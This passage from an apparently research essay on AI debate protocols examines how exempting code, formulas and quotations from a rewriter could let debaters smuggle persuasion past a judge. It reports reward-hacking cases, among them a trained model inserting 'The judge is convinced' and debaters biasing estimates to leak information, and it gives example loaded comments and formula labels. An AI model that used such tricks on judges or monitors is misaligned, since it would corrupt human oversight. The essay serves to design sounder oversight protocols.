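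Only canonical conversion shows the judge that the trial found no overall difference, because it always displays the whole sentence a quotation comes from, though a system that uses program verification could do the same. Canonical conversion also needs the most software, and a faulty converter could damage exact content as a careless rewriter does.

### Persuasion inside the marks

A system could let debaters tag only code, formulas, numbers, citations and quotations as exempt from rewriting. Debaters would still gain by moving persuasive wording inside the tags. Suppose an emphatic sentence raises a debater's chance of winning by two percentage points if it reaches the judge intact, and the rewriter neutralises nine in ten such sentences. The sentence would then add 0.2 points on average in ordinary prose, but the full two points inside tags. Training that rewards wins would favour the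 tagged version, even if nobody designed the debater to look for loopholes.

A code comment can hold a whole sentence:

`significant = p_value < 0.05 # no reasonable person could still doubt this drug`

A formula can hold one too, because LaTeX lets an author put ordinary words inside mathematics with the command `\text`. The judge might see this:

> proven protection for every patient = 1 − (20/2000)/(40/2000) = 0.5

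The arithmetic is right, so a program that recalculates the formula will accept it. But the label on the left is false, because the trial did not show that the drug protects every patient.

This is a prediction about what debaters would learn, since no published debate experiment appears to have trained them with exempted spans. The closest evidence is from Kenton and colleagues' study of debate training. When they trained a model to solve mathematics problems for a judge with no critic present, it began to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In a version with a weaker judge, one such remark was "The judge is convinced". A rewriter would probably delete that line from prose, but would have to leave it in a comment marked as exempt.

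Telling debaters to mark only exact content would probably not be enough. Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for the critic, one of which told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. The reward favoured attacking every solution, and the critic learned the same hostile nitpicking with either prompt. Some debaters might exploit the exemption without any training. Carro and colleagues' prompt, for example, tells debaters to combine logical reasoning with "persuasive rhetoric" and to remember that winning is the primary objective.

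An opponent may reduce the gain. In Kenton's debates with the standard judge, the solver faced a critic and did not develop the habit of impersonation. A critic could likewise point out that a comment proves nothing, though this would use words it needs for its own case.

### Who may mark a span

Debaters should still have some say, because a program will miss some exact content, such as "one in fifty". A reasonable compromise is to let the debater nominate a span and have a program decide whether to exempt it:

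| Nominated span | Condition for exemption |
|---|---|
| Number | It contains only digits, number words, units and mathematical signs |
| Formula | It contains only numbers, symbols that the argument defines, and mathematical signs |
| Code | It parses, and the program first moves any comments into the prose |
| Citation | It matches a record in a database |
| Quotation | The words occur in the source |

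Anything that fails the tests for exemption goes to the rewriter. The label "proven protection for every patient" would fail because it contains words, and the rewriter could then treat it as a claim. A variable called `decisive_proof` would pass, so code also needs canonical names.

Quotations that do not occur in the source need different treatment, because the rewriter might correct them if they are left unlocked. Locking them and labelling them as unverified would let a debater put any slogan in quotation marks and get it to the judge unchanged. The label is only a partial defence, because Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes. The system could instead return a failed quotation to the debater once for correction. If it fails again, the judge would see only a note that the debater offered a quotation that does not occur in the source, but the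 opponent could still see the quotation itself.

The debater should not be able to refuse protection either. In the drug argument, the restriction "among patients who completed the course" weakens the debater's case, so the debater might not nominate it, hoping the rewriter will drop it. The program should therefore protect what it recognises even if the debater doesn't nominate it, and the opponent should be able to nominate spans in the debater's argument.

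Checking each span still leaves the debater free to choose among true statements. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse this freedom mathematically, using a protocol in which one debater estimates a series of probabilities and the other can challenge any estimate. The judge tests a challenged estimate but rejects it only if it is wrong by more than a set margin. The first debater can therefore bias every estimate slightly and still win.

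Holland and colleagues study a debater who uses this margin to give the judge information about something outside the question. They show that even if each round reveals very little, the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose testing for consistent deviations across rounds as well as within each one, which makes more work for the judge.

Their result suggests a weakness in any check that considers one span at a time, though it does not show that exempted text changes verdicts. A debater could choose a slightly flattering variable name, unit and quotation, each within the rules, and repeat the pattern in every round. Limits on exempted text should therefore cover the whole debate as well as each argument.

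### Caps in debate experiments

Debate researchers already limit how much debaters can write, and some limit quotations separately. These are the limits for one debater in one turn:

| Experiment | Limit on the argument | Limit on quotations within it |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 750 characters | 250 characters |
| *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* | 100 words in the prompt; 500 characters of output | 100 words in the prompt |
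| Khan and colleagues | 150 words | None mentioned |
| Kenton and colleagues | 50, 100 or 150 words, for critiques and rebuttals only | None mentioned |

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, tested whether adding randomness to debates between GPT-3.5 models helps the judge find the right answer. They limited each argument to 100 words, including quotations, and let the quotations run to almost 100 words, so a debater could fill nearly the whole argument with them. They did not enforce either word limit. A 500-character limit on output probably mattered more, since 100 words of English usually take about 600 characters.

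Michael and colleagues chose their limits after pilot debates, in which debaters did not always use up longer limits and shorter ones sometimes made it hard to make a complete argument. In the main experiment, two human debaters together quoted an average of 362 new characters per round, out of a possible 500, while two GPT-4 debaters quoted only 127. The quotation limit therefore did not cause GPT-4's weak use of evidence. Part of the problem was repetition, since 35% of the text that GPT-4 quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for people.

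These experiments do not show which quotation limit is best, because none of them compared judges' accuracy under different limits. Michael and colleagues also point out that other kinds of questions may need different limits.

### How a cap can remove context

A tight cap can do more harm to an honest debater than to a misleading one. Suppose each debater may quote 60 characters from the trial report:

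| Quotation | Characters | Fits the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| "Infections halved" | 17 | Yes |
| "Infections halved among patients who completed the course" | 57 | Yes |
| "we found no difference among all patients assigned to it" | 56 | Yes |
| The whole sentence | 116 | No |

The misleading debater needs 17 characters and has room for two more quotations of the same length. An honest debater who wants to report both results doesn't have enough room. The opponent could quote the second half, but would then have almost no characters left for other evidence. With Michael's limit of 250 characters, the whole sentence fits twice.

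A cap should therefore allow at least a few complete sentences from the kind of source under debate. If a debater exceeds it, the system should send the argument back, because cutting the text automatically could remove the second half of a quotation. For overall length, Khan and colleagues similarly asked for 100 words and rejected drafts under 70 or over 150. Kenton and colleagues reduced the critic's reward in proportion to the excess, which discourages long text during training but does not prevent it.

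### Equal caps and exempted shares

Both sides should have the same cap on exempted text, since length alone can win debates. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament in which debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words, and the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, tended to favour longer arguments. If exempted text did not count towards the word limit, a debater could add code or quotations to make its argument longer than its opponent's.

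Equal caps can still have unequal effects. One debater may need a single line to show that a program fails, while the other needs a page of code to show that it works. The system could let either side ask for more space and give both the same extra amount.

Another option is to cap the share of an argument that can be exempt. Michael's limits allow quotations to make up to a third of a full-length argument. In the original drug argument, the program replaced six spans with placeholders. These spans contain 133 of the 404 characters (33%), so the argument would just pass a one-third limit. A short proof would fail because almost all of it is formulas.

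A share cap also rewards padding. A debater who wants to exempt 200 characters under a one-third limit has to write at least 600, and may add empty prose to get there. A fixed character limit for each type of content avoids this. Quotations and code need a cap because they can contain whole sentences, whereas plain numbers hardly can. Repeated spans should count every time, so that a debater who writes "50% lower risk" in every round uses up more of the limit each time.

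### An illustrative rule

Whether to exempt a particular kind of span depends on how two risks compare. Rewriting may alter the content, and exempting it may let persuasion through. A simple rule, offered only as an illustration, is to exempt a span when

*c* × *f* > *r* × *s*

Here *c* is the chance that rewriting alters the span, and *f* is the chance that the alteration causes a wrong verdict. *r* is the chance that the span carries persuasion that rewriting would remove, and *s* is the chance that this persuasion causes a wrong verdict.

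Suppose *c* = 0.02, *f* = 0.5, *r* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.05. Then *c* × *f* = 0.010 and *r* × *s* = 0.005. Rewriting 1,000 such spans would cause about ten wrong verdicts, and exempting them would cause about five, so the rule favours exemption. Changing any one of the values can reverse the result:

| Change | *c* × *f* | *r* × *s* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.005 | Exempt |
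| The rewriter copies better (*c* = 0.005) | 0.0025 | 0.005 | Rewrite |
| The span matters less to the verdict (*f* = 0.1) | 0.002 | 0.005 | Rewrite |
| Debaters hide persuasion there more often (*r* = 0.4) | 0.010 | 0.020 | Rewrite |
| The judge is easier to sway (*s* = 0.15) | 0.010 | 0.015 | Rewrite |

With the other values unchanged, the two risks are equal when *c* is 0.01, and rewriting is the better choice if the rewriter alters fewer than one span in a hundred. As models copy more accurately, the case for exemption weakens, because *c* falls without debaters becoming less persuasive or judges becoming harder to fool. A checker that caught most harmful changes before the judge read them would have the same effect, as long as it still let the rewriter remove a comment or a loaded name.

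The starting values are invented, but some are close to measurements from other settings. In Kartáč and colleagues' veterinary test, the stronger models paraphrased roughly 1–3% of the excerpts they were supposed to copy, which is close to *c* = 0.02. In Moon and colleagues' experiment, the comment "correct code" made GPT-4o accept about 12 more of every hundred wrong Python programs. If half of all programs are wrong, that is about six extra wrong verdicts per hundred programs, close to *s* = 0.05, although this ignores the correct programs that GPT-4o would have rejected without the comment.

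Nobody appears to have measured *f*. Michael and colleagues' analysis of errors gives a rough idea of how much evidence matters compared with style. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had failed to present important evidence. Rhetoric and style had persuaded the judge in 8%, or about two debates. This favours protecting evidence, at least when the judges are human and the debaters haven't been trained to exploit them. Style could matter more with model judges and debaters trained against them.

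The value of *r* depends on the exemption policy. Before training, perhaps one code comment in ten contains a slogan. If the system exempts comments, training may raise the share to nine in ten, and a decision based on the earlier figure would be wrong. A system should therefore estimate *r* from debaters that have trained under the policy, and measure it again as they improve.

The rule also treats all wrong verdicts as equally harmful. A random copying error may hurt either side and teaches a debater little, but a slogan that wins a debate earns a reward, so the debater is likely to use it again. This is a reason to give *r* × *s* more weight than *c* × *f* during training.

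The rule works best on small pieces of text, so it is better to judge the two parts of the line of code in the drug argument separately. The comparison, `p_value < 0.05`, is worth exempting because it contains no persuasion and a mistake in it could easily mislead the judge. The comment can be rewritten, since it is purely persuasive and changing it doesn't harm the program.

### Separate evidence lists

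The system could also take exact content out of the argument altogether and put it in a numbered list. The rewriter would then work only on the prose:

> The argument is that the drug prevents infection. Among patients who completed the course, infection was less common in the treated group (E1). The formula gives the relative reduction (E2). The analysis code compares the p-value with a threshold (E3), and a trial report describes the result (E4).

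| Item | Evidence |
|---|---|
| E1 | 40 of 2,000 untreated and 20 of 2,000 treated patients became infected (p = 0.009) |
| E2 | 1 − (20/2000)/(40/2000) = 0.5 |
| E3 | `p_value < 0.05` |
| E4 | "Infections halved" |

A list makes caps easy to apply because a program can count its characters. It also lets the judge look at the evidence without the debater's commentary. This could help, since Khan and colleagues' model judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations. But the judge saw no arguments in that version, so the result does not show that separating quotations from arguments on the page would have the same benefit.

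The order of the listed quotations also matters. Holland and colleagues include the order of disclosure among the choices that honest debaters can exploit. A program could remove some of that freedom by listing quotations in the order they appear in the source, as Michael and colleagues' software did. If one side quoted the sailor's claim that he never left the ship and the other quoted his later admission, the list would show the claim first.

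The main drawback of a list is that it separates claims from their support. In the example, the judge has to look up E1 to learn how much less common infection was, and may not bother. An explanation of a formula is also hard to follow when the formula is somewhere else. The rewriter can also mix up references, for example by swapping E1 and E4, so that the judge looks for the infection counts and finds a quotation. A program that tracks references could catch some of these errors.

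Making debaters write in a fixed structure might also make their arguments worse. Kenton and colleagues required the lone solver to write its visible solution in numbered steps of limited length. Its accuracy peaked lower than without the requirement and then fell quickly. They speculate that the formatting took capacity away from the mathematics. Letting the debater write as usual and having a program build the evidence list from the argument would avoid this problem.

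Michael and colleagues recommend that future debates use free text with evidence placed among the arguments. Keeping exact content in the argument seems the better default, especially for short numbers that mean little outside their sentence. A system can also list this content beside the argument, and put code or tables too long for a paragraph only in the list.
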